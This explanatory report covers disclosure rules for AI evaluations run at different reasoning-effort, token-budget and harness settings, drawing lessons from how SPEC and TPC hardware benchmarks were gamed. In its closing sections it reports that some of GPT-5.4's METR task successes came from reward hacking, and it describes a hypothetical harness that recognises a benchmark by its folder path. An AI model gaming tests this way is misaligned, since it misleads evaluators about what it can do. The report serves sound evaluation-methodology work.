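# Disclosure rules for AI evaluations run at different inference compute settings

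## What inference compute settings are and why a score depends on them

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, and the public usually sees the result as a single score, such as the share of tasks the model solved. The score depends on both the model and its inference compute, which is the computation the model uses while answering rather than during training. Testers control inference compute through a handful of settings, and the same model can score very differently under different settings. Disclosure rules specify what information about these settings a report must include, so that readers can tell what a score means and which other scores they can compare it with.

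An early public example came in December 2024, when ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs puzzle benchmarks meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model at two compute settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports results on 100 private tasks from its first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. The model scored 75.7% in a run that stayed within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit, and 87.5% in a run with about 172 times the compute. Both scores are correct, but a reader would need both to judge what o3 could do at an ordinary price and how much better it could do with more compute. ARC Prize responded by requiring its performance reports to include efficiency, with cost as the first proxy.

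The result is now out of date, as ARC Prize's *Results* lists several models from November 2026 at 98.5% on the same benchmark. Testers now commonly run a current model at several levels of reasoning effort. For example, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels.

### One task, from prompt to score

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model does a round of computation for each token it writes, so token counts are the usual measure of inference compute. They work best for comparing runs of the same model, since a large model does more computation per token than a small one.

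Suppose a tester asks a model to repair a bug in a software project. The tester runs the model through a harness, which is software that writes the prompt, passes messages back and forth, stores any memory, and controls whether the model can retry and when it stops. The harness also provides tools, which are functions the model can call to search files, run commands or look something up.

The model's first reply probably begins with reasoning. According to OpenAI's developer guide, this can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Users of OpenAI's API cannot see these tokens but pay for them as output. Reasoning effort is a provider's setting, with levels such as low, high or max, that influences how much a model reasons before it answers or acts.

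Sampling temperature acts at the same point, on every token. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the temperature determines how strongly the choice favours the most likely ones. A higher temperature produces more variety between attempts. Testers cannot always adjust it: according to the how-to site All Things How, at least one Claude model returns an error if a request sets a non-default temperature. A report on such a model can only record that the default applied.

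Next the model calls a tool to open a file. The harness opens it and adds the contents to the text the model will read on its next turn. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including reasoning tokens. What stays in the window from one turn to the next is a setting, and its default can change between models. In OpenAI's interface, models released before GPT-5.6 did not carry reasoning from earlier turns into the next one by default, but GPT-5.6 models do. A tester who upgrades from an older model to GPT-5.6 and keeps the default settings therefore also changes whether earlier reasoning is carried forward.

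On a long repair, the context window fills up. The harness can then end the run, discard old material, or use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary. If the summary omits a failed fix, the model may well try it again. These choices matter enough that ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses side by side. In its Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chose to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

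Several limits can end the attempt. The most important for a report is the token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens a model may use on one attempt at a task. A budget is hard to interpret unless the report states which tokens count. In a run of fifty steps, the model may read the opening prompt fifty times, and a total that includes the repeats can be many times larger than one that leaves them out. Some limits with similar names are not enforced. For example, All Things How describes the "task budgets" in Anthropic's interface as advisory.

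A separate cap applies to each reply. OpenAI warns that a response may reach this cap before any visible text appears, so the user pays for the reasoning but receives no answer. It recommends that users who are starting out reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. A scoring script will most likely mark an empty reply as a failure, and readers cannot tell from the final percentage whether the model ran out of tokens or answered incorrectly.

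If the model submits a repair, the project's tests can check it, and the harness may then allow another attempt. If the harness also reports whether the submitted answer was correct, the model has received oracle feedback. A programmer with a good test suite might have such feedback in real work, but a doctor making a diagnosis would not. Evaluators call the effort to draw out a model's best performance elicitation, and most of that effort goes into the choices just described.

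### Three ways to spend more compute

A tester can give a model more compute by letting it reason longer within one reply, take more steps within one attempt, or make more attempts in parallel. All three raise the token count, but they suit different tasks and fail in different ways.

Longer reasoning helps when the model already has the information it needs, as with a proof or a puzzle. The effort level and the cap on each reply control how long the model can reason. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, which differed from the preview. It scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize refused to rank that score because the answers that came back first were also more likely to be correct. On tasks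 that both medium and high effort solved, high effort consistently used more tokens to reach the same answer.

More steps help when a model has to act on something and see what happens. An agent (a model that works through a task by using tools) can run code, read the error and try a different fix. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this the serial use of compute. AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out that a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, while short ones still get a full attempt. One simulated cyberattack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A model that fails a task like that may only have run out of budget. AISI therefore prefers a budget sweep, which measures performance over a range of token budgets instead of at one.

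Parallel attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds, but the score also depends on how the attempts are turned into one result. The tester can count the task as solved if any attempt solved it. This measure is called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Alternatively, the system itself has to settle on an answer, for instance by majority vote, which is usually harder. Pass@k is a fair picture of practical use only where somebody can easily recognise the attempt that worked. That is true of a software exploit, because a user can check whether it opens the system, but not of legal advice.

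o3's score rose to 87.5% because it made more parallel attempts at each task, not because it reasoned longer in each attempt. ARC Prize's table shows that the cheaper run used 6 samples per task and 33.5 million tokens in total, while the more expensive run used 1,024 samples per task and 5.7 billion tokens. That is about 170 times as many attempts, at about 56,000 tokens each in both runs. Because attempts can run in parallel, the time per task rose much less than the compute, from 1.3 minutes to 13.8. ARC Prize did not explain how the system turned 1,024 samples into one answer, so a reader cannot tell exactly what kind of ability the 87.5% measures.

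### Why an effort label is not a quantity of compute

Reports often describe a run only by its effort level, such as "high" or "max". This label records what the tester asked for. Anthropic's *Effort*, documentation for its Claude models, calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The setting influences the model's reasoning, tool calls and reply text, but the model still adapts to the task. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a Claude model at low effort may skip reasoning on a simple task but will still reason about a sufficiently difficult one. A difficult problem at low effort can therefore use more tokens than an easy problem at high effort. The tester sets the hard limit on output with a separate parameter.

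The same effort level can also mean different amounts of reasoning on different models. Anthropic recalibrated the levels for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so a given level does not produce the same amount of reasoning as it did on Sonnet 5. The default level is medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and high on Opus 5. OpenAI's levels vary by model, and some of its models have a separate "pro" mode that does more work at the same effort level. Because each company defines its own levels, comparing two companies' models "at high effort" doesn't ensure that they do the same amount of reasoning.

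A higher effort setting does not always use more total compute. In ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games without instructions, the run at max effort in the Standard harness cost $26,098. Every lower effort level cost more, up to $49,791 with effort set to none. This is probably because a model that reasons less per move needs more moves, and each move adds tokens. The effort label is therefore informative only when reported with the number of tokens used.

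### SPEC, TPC and MLCommons

Computer makers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. A machine's measured speed depended on how the seller set up the test, and every seller had a reason to set it up favourably. Three consortia have since written common rules for such tests, and theirs is the longest record of competitors agreeing on what to disclose.

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit founded in 1988, is best known for measuring how fast processors, together with memory and compilers, run demanding programs. It has more than 120 members, including hardware and software vendors, universities and government agencies (SPEC, 2026), and AMD, Arm, Intel and NVIDIA all sit on the committee for its processor benchmarks. The latest suite, from May 2026, contains 52 benchmarks, including a Python interpreter and a chess engine. Each suite comes with written run rules,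 which specify how anyone may run the benchmark and how they must report the results. In *SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suites*, Silber-Chaussumier gives the committee chair's view that rivals take part because each company gains more from a measure buyers trust than from a test skewed in its favor, and none could build a trusted measure alone. The chair has an interest in saying so, but the members have cooperated for nearly four decades.

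The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) tests database systems that handle transactions such as bank withdrawals and shop purchases. Its members are mainly companies that sell the hardware and database software. Before the council existed, according to *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998), vendors advertised results on TP1, a loosely defined test that inflated the numbers by leaving out the network and the time users spend thinking. When Jim Gray and 24 colleagues proposed a stricter test in 1985, vendors dropped the requirements that slowed them down and kept advertising. The claims lost credibility with the press and customers, which hurt honest vendors too. In August 1988 the analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the council. Its first benchmark, TPC-A, followed in November 1989 and required a full disclosure report describing the system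 and the test in enough detail to repeat the test. The council later had to tighten its rules after disputes over products tuned for the test.

MLCommons is the youngest of the three and the closest to AI. It grew out of MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for the speed and efficiency of machine learning systems, which engineers and researchers from Baidu, Google, Harvard, Stanford and Berkeley began planning in February 2018. Google's *From MLPerf to MLCommons* (2020) says everyone in the room had doubts, because machine learning is a poorly understood random process that runs on very diverse systems. The founders still wanted an industry standard, and they set up MLCommons in 2020 to maintain it. According to MLCommons' *Our Members*, it has more than 125 members, which are technology companies, academics and researchers. It now has a working group on the risks and reliability of AI systems.

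Most of these tests differ greatly from an AI evaluation because, in a typical hardware test, the work is fixed and the tester measures speed, so a slower machine gives the same answer later. SPEC gives the example of a program that plays the board game Othello. The reference machine took 37,556 seconds to run it and a newer system took 2,956, so the newer system scores 12.7. SPEC checks the output only to make sure that both machines did the same work.

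A model with a smaller token budget may give a worse answer, or none. SPEC requires correct output before a result counts, but AI evaluations measure correctness itself, which changes with the resources used. An AI evaluator can fix the budget and compare quality, or fix quality and compare the resources used, but a single number can't report both. The TPC's practice is closer to what AI evaluations need, because TPC-A results paired throughput with the price of the system. The first result, in July 1990, was 33 transactions per second at $25,500 for each transaction per second. But TPC-A still required every system to process its transactions correctly, and spending more money increased throughput without improving correctness.

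## How hardware benchmarks were gamed and which rules followed

SPEC and the TPC wrote many of their rules only after vendors had found a way around the earlier ones. Four episodes from the mid-1980s to 2024 led to much of what the rules now contain. In some of them, a careful reader could spot the trick in the published results, but in others even a complete report would have revealed nothing wrong, so the remedy had to be something other than disclosure.

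### DebitCredit without the difficult parts

Gray and his colleagues modelled their 1985 test, DebitCredit, on a bank's cash machines. The tester had to simulate the terminals, the network and the pauses while customers think, and 95% of transactions had to finish in less than a second. The number of users and the size of the database had to grow with the transaction rate. According to Shanley, the vendor also had to publish the price of the whole system, including five years of maintenance.

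DebitCredit specified what a system had to do and left the code to each vendor. This let any company take part, but it also meant that every vendor ran its own version and nobody supervised the tests. A machine tested without the terminals and the network did less work for each transaction, so it completed more transactions per second.

Shanley gives no figure for the inflation, but the TPC's first two benchmarks give a rough idea of how much the missing parts cost. TPC-A included terminals and a network. TPC-B, which followed in August 1990 after a long argument among the members, used the same bank transaction without them. The first TPC-A system cost $25,500 for each transaction per second, and the first TPC-B system, about a year later, cost $4,167. The two systems differed in other ways, so the omitted parts explain only some of the sixfold gap.

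TPC-A replaced the many private versions with one. It relaxed the time limit to two seconds for 90% of transactions, required ten simulated terminals for each transaction per second, and added tests that the database kept its data intact. These rules stopped vendors from quoting a peak rate that no working bank could sustain. The full disclosure report let rivals check the results, and they began complaining as soon as the first ones came out. The TPC had no procedure for hearing complaints and spent the next year and a half creating one.

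Vendors still got better at the test itself despite disclosure. The top TPC-A score eventually reached 3,692 transactions per second, 111 times the first result. Shanley attributes the increase partly to faster products and partly to vendors learning from each other how best to run the benchmark, and concludes that real performance rose far less.

An AI benchmark that publishes its tasks but lets each tester choose the harness has much the same problem as DebitCredit. Two companies can truthfully report scores on the same benchmark even though they ran different tests. Disclosure is the main safeguard in this case, because a reader who knows what each company left out can at least avoid comparing the scores.

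### matrix300 and the compiler that saw it coming

SPEC avoided DebitCredit's problem by distributing its benchmarks as source code, which testers normally may not change. But the tester chooses the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the processor, and a compiler can rearrange the work as long as the answer is correct.

The first SPEC suite, from October 1989, contained ten programs. One of them, matrix300, did little except multiply matrices. The textbook supplement *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks* reports that matrix300 spent 99% of its time in a single line of code, so any company that could speed up that line would speed up the whole program. Several companies bought or wrote compiler technology to do so.

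The technique, called blocking, reduces the time a processor spends waiting for memory. Multiplying two 300 × 300 matrices takes 300³, or 27 million, multiplications. The simplest program computes one number of the answer at a time, reading a row of the first matrix and a column of the second. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. At eight bytes per number, each matrix takes up 720,000 bytes, more than most workstation caches of the time could hold. By the time the program needed a column again, the cache had usually discarded it, and the processor had to fetch it from the slower main memory.

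A blocking compiler rewrites the loops so that the program multiplies small square tiles that fit in the cache. If each tile is b numbers wide, the program uses each number about b times before discarding it, so the number of fetches falls from roughly 2n³ to 2n³/b. With tiles 30 wide, it falls from 54 million to 1.8 million. The processor still does all 27 million multiplications, but it rarely waits for data. SPEC had included matrix300 partly to test the memory system, and blocking removed most of the memory traffic that made it a useful test.

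On an IBM Powerstation 550, an enhanced compiler with this technique made matrix300 more than nine times faster. It also sped up nasa7, another collection of small numerical routines, but had essentially no effect on the other eight programs. With the enhanced compiler, the machine ran matrix300 729.8 times as fast as SPEC's reference computer, and the other programs about 30 to 140 times as fast.

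The headline score, SPECmark89, was the geometric mean of the ten ratios (the tenth root of their product). A ninefold gain on one program multiplies that mean by the tenth root of nine, or about 1.25, so a single line of code could raise a computer's overall rating by a quarter.

Nobody had broken a rule. In *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, a 1992 article in the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report, Case called the optimisation legitimate and useful in many environments. Case blamed the suite for giving matrix300 so much weight that buyers would overestimate how much blocking could speed up their own programs. The program's input data were also constants written into the code, so an aggressive compiler could work out much of the answer in advance and skip the calculation.

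SPEC responded in January 1992 with new suites that dropped matrix300, doubled the number of programs to 20, and moved all input data into separate files that a compiler could not read ahead of time. The floating-point rating of an IBM POWERstation 560 was 40% lower on the new suite than on the old one, while the rating of a Sun SPARCstation 2 fell only 17%. Many vendors kept quoting the old scores because they were higher.

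Disclosure partly worked in this case. SPEC published the ratio for each program, so anyone who looked could see that matrix300's was far higher than the rest. Dixit's *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* therefore urged readers to use all ten ratios instead of the single number. But a buyer who saw only the single number was still misled, and publishing more detail could not make matrix300 a good test again. The AI equivalent of the ten ratios is a score for each task or group of tasks, which shows whether a harness improved the model's work in general or only on one kind of problem.

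Replacing one program did not stop vendors from choosing different compiler options, known as flags, for each program. In the survey *Benchmarking*, Weicker (2002), an engineer long active in SPEC, recalls that the notes on flags grew from a few short lines for a whole suite to as many as three lines of small print for a single program. Some flags made the compiler assume that a program had a certain property, which made that program faster but could make programs without that property fail. Few customers had the time or knowledge to tune their own software this way.

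After much debate, SPEC settled in January 1994 on two scores, a baseline that restricted vendors to a set of flags common to the suite and an optional peak score that gave them more choice of flags. Tech Monitor reported that SPEC had backed away from requiring vendors to disclose the baseline beside the higher figure, and that the newsletter Benchpress could not find one vendor that had included the baseline in its publicity. SPEC made the baseline compulsory with its 1995 suite. According to SPEC's *What's New for the CPU95 Benchmarks*, the new tools also took the median of several runs, so vendors could no longer report a single unusually fast run.

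### Oracle's discrete transactions and the TPC's ban

In mid-1992 Oracle announced version 7 of its database, along with new TPC-A and TPC-B results. On one computer, a VAX 6000-560, the TPC-B score rose from 153 to 315 transactions per second. Levine (1992), who worked at Tandem, a rival company, wrote in *Oracle TPC Benchmarks and "discrete transactions"* that Oracle had probably made some genuine improvements but had also changed how it ran the benchmark, using an option called discrete transactions. Because the improvements probably raised the score too, the increase is an upper limit on what the option contributed.

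A database normally does extra work to protect each transaction and to let it perform any sequence of operations. According to Tech Monitor, discrete transactions skipped much of this work and kept only the safeguards that TPC-A required, so they ran much less code. One restriction, according to a critic quoted in *Re: Discreet transactions?* (1994), was that a transaction could not write to the same page of storage twice. The benchmark's simple bank transaction could run under that limit, but the critic could think of no practical application that would.

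In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding the discrete transactions option solely to inflate its TPC-A scores. Oracle replied that it had followed the specification, and Shanley grants that Oracle had a point. The TPC required commercially available software, and discrete transactions came with a product that anyone could buy. Its rules did not prohibit features that customers had no use for.

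The TPC added a clause against benchmark specials in September 1993 because of Oracle's discrete transactions option. Clause 0.2 bans any system, product, technology or pricing that exists mainly to improve TPC results and has no corresponding use in real applications. The ban took effect for TPC-A and TPC-B in June 1994. Oracle chose not to test its option against the clause and had withdrawn all of its results by October, so the TPC never decided whether discrete transactions were a benchmark special.

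The results had stood for about two years because the TPC had no rule that allowed it to act on the problem. Secrecy had little to do with the delay, since a competitor had described the problem in public within two months and everyone in the industry already knew about it.

The ban on benchmark specials was hard to apply. In a July 1993 discussion preserved in *Re: Oracle threatens to sue Standish over an article* (Shaw, 1993), Hal Berenson of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) asked how a vendor could ever prove that a feature was not a benchmark special. He asked whether the vendor would have to produce customers who used the feature, and whether one would be enough, or two, or ten. DEC was among the companies that pushed for the ban, yet a former DEC engineer admits in *Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating* (2007) that every database product, including DEC's, has features inspired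 by TPC tests, some with fairly narrow uses. Benchmarks are supposed to encourage improvements, so a feature cannot be condemned just because a test inspired it.

Materialized views, which reached the TPC's tests a few years later, were harder to object to because they had a legitimate use. A materialized view stores the result of a calculation in advance so that the database can look it up when a user asks, which helps businesses that run the same report every morning. But the queries in TPC-D, the council's benchmark for business analysis, were public, so vendors could prepare views specifically for them. *All's Fair?* (Otey, 1999) describes how Oracle offered $1 million to anyone who could show that Microsoft's database was not 100 times slower than Oracle's on one TPC-D query.

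The ban on benchmark specials, meaning features built only to improve benchmark results, did little against a feature with real uses. The TPC therefore replaced TPC-D with two benchmarks, TPC-R, which allowed optimisation based on advance knowledge of the queries, and TPC-H, which did not. Vendors published only two TPC-R results, and Weicker infers that customers did not think the prepared version represented their own work. Weicker argues that the same risk affects any benchmark whose methods and data are known in advance. Every AI benchmark with public questions is in this category.

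### Intel's compiler and 523.xalancbmk_r

The most recent of the four cases concerns 523.xalancbmk_r, a program that converts XML documents into other formats. It is one of ten programs in a suite from SPEC CPU 2017, the predecessor of the current benchmark. In early 2024 SPEC ruled that certain versions of Intel's compiler had used prior knowledge of the program's code and data to apply a narrowly applicable optimisation. SPEC stopped publishing results that used it and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*, attached a note to more than 2,600 existing results.

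Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by the news site Phoronix that the optimisation could raise the overall integer score by 9%. Since that score is a geometric mean of ten ratios, the one affected program would have to run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09 to the tenth power) to produce that rise.

In one of the annotated results, SPEC lists an xFusion server with two Intel Xeon Gold 6326 processors at 449 on 523.xalancbmk_r and 282 overall. If the Phoronix estimate held for this server, it would have scored about 190 on that program and 259 overall without the optimisation.

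ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared an HPE server with two Intel Platinum 8490H processors and the older compiler to a Dell server with two Platinum 8580 processors and a newer compiler without the optimisation. The 8580 has almost the same core design as the 8490H but runs at higher clock speeds. The Dell server was faster on nine of the ten programs, as expected, but markedly slower on 523.xalancbmk_r. The servers differed in more than the compiler, so this was not a controlled experiment, but the other differences should have favoured the Dell.

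Neither disclosure nor the baseline rule caught the problem. The xFusion report gives the exact compiler version and lists every flag. The affected score is a baseline score, obtained with one set of flags for all programs in each language, and the tester did not run the optional peak version. The special treatment was inside the compiler, and no flag indicated it. xFusion may well not have known about it.

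SPEC published the xFusion result in April 2023 and regenerated the report with the warning in late January 2024. ServeTheHome notes that Intel had already removed the optimisation from its newer compiler by then. SPEC could still work out which results were affected because every report recorded the compiler version. An AI report that names its harness version and exact model version lets later investigators do the same, even if nobody suspects a problem when it is published.

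### How SPEC now defines a benchmark special

A suspicious score proves little by itself, as Weicker (1995) explained in *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence*. The article is about eqntott, a program in SPEC's 1989 and 1992 suites that spent around 80% of its time in one short subroutine comparing lists of 16-bit numbers. Some compilers sped this up by loading two or four numbers at once. Weicker accepted that this was legitimate if done properly, although eqntott gained far more from it than most programs would.

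Weicker proposed asking whether such an optimisation still produces correct code for every other program, and whether it also speeds up programs similar to the benchmark. To answer the second question, investigators would write a program that was almost the benchmark and see whether the compiler treated it the same way. Weicker called this more of an art than a technology, and SPEC's members disagreed about whether the organisation should judge individual optimisations at all. SPEC retired eqntott with its 1995 suite. Changing the programs from time to time also gave vendors less reason to tune for any one of them.

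The rules for SPEC CPU 2026 are much more specific. SPEC defines a benchmark special as a performance method that someone has tuned to a SPEC benchmark so artificially or narrowly that it does not reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code. A performance method can be as small as one optimisation in a compiler, and the definition extends to "magic numbers", constants chosen because they happen to suit the benchmark. Real-world code has to come from widely used, production-quality software that does meaningful work. Four tests put the definition into practice:

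- Test A identifies a special. A method is one if it recognises the benchmark from a name, path or other SPEC-specific marker, if the compiler contains parts of the benchmark's code or data, or if the method depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark before compilation.
- Test B clears a method. The vendor must show that it takes effect on at least one piece of independent real-world code and improves performance by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of 10 runs with the method on and off.
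- Test C lists signs that a method is a special, such as preconditions so specific that no real program would be likely to meet them.
- Test D lists signs that it is not, such as usefulness across a common class of programs, magic numbers that are also close to the best choice for some real program, or acceptance into a compiler maintained by an open community.

A method that meets only test A is a special, and one that meets only test B is not. If a method meets both or neither, SPEC's committee has to weigh the signs in C and D, so a method that fails both tests may still be ruled not a special.

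The threshold in test B is low, since a program that takes 100 seconds with the method off only has to finish in about 98.3 seconds with it on. The other conditions are stricter. The vendor may not write or alter the real-world program to resemble a benchmark, the test system must be generally available, and SPEC must be able to inspect the source code, build scripts and inputs.

Test B requires only one piece of independent code, which also answers Berenson's earlier question about how many customers would be enough. Blocking, the technique that made matrix300 useless as a benchmark, would pass because many scientific programs multiply large matrices. The test would be right to allow the compiler technique, but it would leave the bad benchmark in place, so SPEC reserves a separate power to modify or remove benchmarks. Intel's transformation, as SPEC described it in 2024, would fall under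 the last part of test A.

### Three AI practices under the same tests

SPEC wrote these tests for compilers and hardware. In this report's adaptation to AI, a "performance method" means any prompt, tool or harness feature that raises a score, and "real-world code" means tasks that people bring to a model for their own purposes and that nobody wrote to resemble the benchmark.

The 1.75% threshold does not transfer directly to AI evaluations. Hardware timings barely vary (the xFusion server's three runs of 523.xalancbmk_r took 150, 151 and 150 seconds), but AI scores are much noisier. If a model solves about half its tasks and each attempt is independent, a tester would need roughly 6,500 attempts with a feature on, and as many with it off, before a gain of 1.75 percentage points equalled twice its standard error. Running the same tasks with the feature on and off reduces that number. An AI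 version of test B should keep the comparison on independent work but set a threshold that the sample is large enough to detect.

A prompt for a visual puzzle benchmark might list the ten transformations its author found most often in the test questions. The list depends on information from the benchmark, so the prompt meets test A. Including sample questions from the test with their answers would be a second reason it meets test A. The list would probably not help on unrelated puzzles, so the author has no defence under test B and the prompt is a benchmark special.

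By contrast, a prompt that tells the model to check its rule against every example before answering would pass, even if its author wrote it with the benchmark in mind. The advice does not depend on anything found only in the test questions, and the author could show that it helps on other puzzles.

Many prompts fall between these two. A tester might try 20 general prompts on the benchmark and keep the one that scores best. SPEC explicitly exempts the equivalent practice of searching for the best compiler flags from its ban on prior information. By analogy, the winning prompt belongs to a tuned configuration and is not a special, and the report should mention the search. If the scoring script cannot read answers without a formatting instruction, that instruction is closer to what SPEC calls a portability flag, a setting that may differ between programs because a program will not run correctly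 without it.

A harness with a general compaction feature can compact a long run without identifying which test it is running, so the feature does not meet test A. For test B, the developer could run long repairs from software projects outside the benchmark with compaction on and off. If compaction raises the success rate by more than the threshold, the feature is not a special. Test D would support the same conclusion if the developer also offers the feature to ordinary customers.

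The details could still cause trouble if, for example, the harness starts to summarise at exactly 180,000 tokens because the developer noticed that most of the benchmark's tasks finish just before that point. That threshold would be a magic number, and the developer would have to show that a similar value is close to the best choice for at least some real work.

Even a feature that passes can distort a comparison, as blocking did. If a benchmark consists almost entirely of very long runs, compaction may raise its score far more than it improves the model's usefulness in a typical job. Since users benefit from compaction, reporting scores with and without it, as ARC Prize does with its two harnesses, would be better than banning it. The next version of the benchmark should also include shorter tasks.

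Suppose a harness detects the test by looking for the benchmark's name in a folder path, then loads extra tools or allows more attempts. This meets the first part of test A. The developer cannot rely on test B either, because the feature never switches on for anyone's real work. This is the clearest special of the three practices. It would still be one if the same tools were useful elsewhere, because the trigger is part of the method being judged. The tools would be acceptable only if the developer offered them for every task of that kind.

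Recognising a kind of task is ordinary good design. A harness may detect failing tests in a project and switch to a debugging routine, much as a compiler recognises a common pattern in code and substitutes faster instructions. Weicker's near-copy of the benchmark is a practical way to distinguish this from recognising the benchmark itself. An evaluator can make such a copy by renaming the folders, rewording the instructions and changing the details of each problem without making it harder. A harness that recognises debugging will do about as well on the copy as on the original, while one that recognises the benchmark will lose its advantage.

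A near-copy of a benchmark is especially valuable for AI because evaluators will often be unable to inspect the model directly. SPEC insists on seeing the code behind a vendor's demonstration, and an evaluator can reasonably ask for the same access to a harness and its prompts. But if a company trained its model on the benchmark's answers, the model may contain them in a form that nobody can find by reading its files. The evaluator then has to rely on how the model performs on questions it cannot have seen.

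## Stating what the score is meant to show

A score reported within the rules can still mislead readers who take it as the answer to a different question. A security team may want to know whether a model could break into a network if set up well. A buyer choosing between two models wants to know which does better under the same conditions. An office worker wants to know how often the assistant will get a job right without any extra setup. Each question needs different settings, so the tester has to decide which question the score will answer before choosing a harness or a token budget.

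The first two claims in the table come from OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a guide for outside organisations that test AI models. The guide's third type of claim, about how well a model's safeguards withstand misuse, requires separate tests. This reference adds the claim about ordinary use.

| Claim | Settings it needs | Evidence to report | Wording it permits |
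|---|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation: how well the system can do | The best harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably use | The harness and how the tester tuned it, the budget, the tokens used, and whether the score was still rising | "With this harness and budget, the system solved X%", and "at least X%" if the score was still rising |
| Controlled comparison: which system does better | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a small set chosen in advance | The shared settings, each system's token use and cost, and any known advantage for one system | "A solved more of these tasks than B under these settings" |
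| Ordinary use: what a typical user will get | The product as a new user receives it, on tasks like the user's own | The product version, the date, the defaults on that date, and where the tasks came from | "In this month, a user who changed nothing could expect about X% on tasks like these" |

### Strong elicitation and lower bounds

A tester who wants to know what a model can do has to test it under conditions that let it perform well. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in long simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, so a tester who left compaction out would have underestimated the model. OpenAI counts such avoidable errors as measurement failures.

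In a July 2026 research note, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, treats a system's score, the share of tasks it solves, as a function of the number of tokens it may use per attempt. If this curve levels off early, one score at a reasonable budget gives readers most of what they need. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the tester knows the score at that budget but not where the curve will flatten.

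The score is then a lower bound. A system with a larger budget can stop where it would have stopped with a smaller one, so with a sensible harness its best score should be no lower and could be much higher. OpenAI cites an AISI test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with performance still improving at 100 million. OpenAI recommends that reports describe such a result as performance under that harness and budget, and state that it is only a lower-bound estimate.

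If the curve is flat, the tester can write that more tokens did not help in the harness used, but a better set of tools might still raise the score.

A lower bound also depends on the successes being real. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Testers should therefore check for cheating before reporting a result as "at least" a given value.

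The difference matters most when a developer uses a low score to argue that a model is safe. A model that completes 30% of a set of attacks can carry out those attacks, and a larger budget won't change that. But to show that the model is too weak to be a threat, the developer needs an upper bound on what it can do, and the test gives only a lower bound. In the simulated attack that no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens, every model would have failed a test capped at 10 million.

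To support the safety argument, the tester would have to spend at least as much as the attackers in question could afford and show that the score had levelled off well below the dangerous range. OpenAI adds that even a low success rate can matter if an attacker can cheaply try again, so the tester also has to state in the report what resources they assume the attacker has.

### METR's fixed setup for comparisons

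In a comparison, equal conditions matter more than getting the best possible result from each system. This can justify a budget that would be far too small for a capability claim. METR's July note cites an AISI test capped at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate the measure it was using to tell them apart.

That measure was the time horizon, which METR developed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In its usual form, the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes is

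p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t)),

where a and b are numbers fitted for each model. The chance is 50% where log t = a/b, and that value of t is the horizon. It measures how difficult a task the model can handle, and the model itself usually finishes much faster than a person would.

METR keeps the tasks, human times, scoring and curve-fitting the same for all models in a version. It also checks every model's runs for reward hacking and whether the token budget was sufficient. The harness can differ between models. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR originally ran most models in one harness, with slight changes for o1 and o1-preview. It now uses a small set of practice tasks to pick a suitable harness for each model before the main test. METR therefore compares models under a common procedure, each in a harness that suits it, so part of any difference in their scores may come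 from the harness.

OpenAI accepts either a single shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance. It suggests its own open-source Codex CLI as a possible shared harness for coding. A tester who uses Codex CLI this way should disclose that OpenAI made it, since OpenAI's models may well be better adapted to it than a rival's.

A fixed setup has to change eventually, and then old and new scores no longer match. When METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January, it changed both the tasks and the software that ran them. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from Vivaria, its in-house system, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI.

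METR re-tested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before and published the old and new estimates side by side. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated time for horizons to double, based on models since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. The models had not changed, so all these differences came from the measurement.

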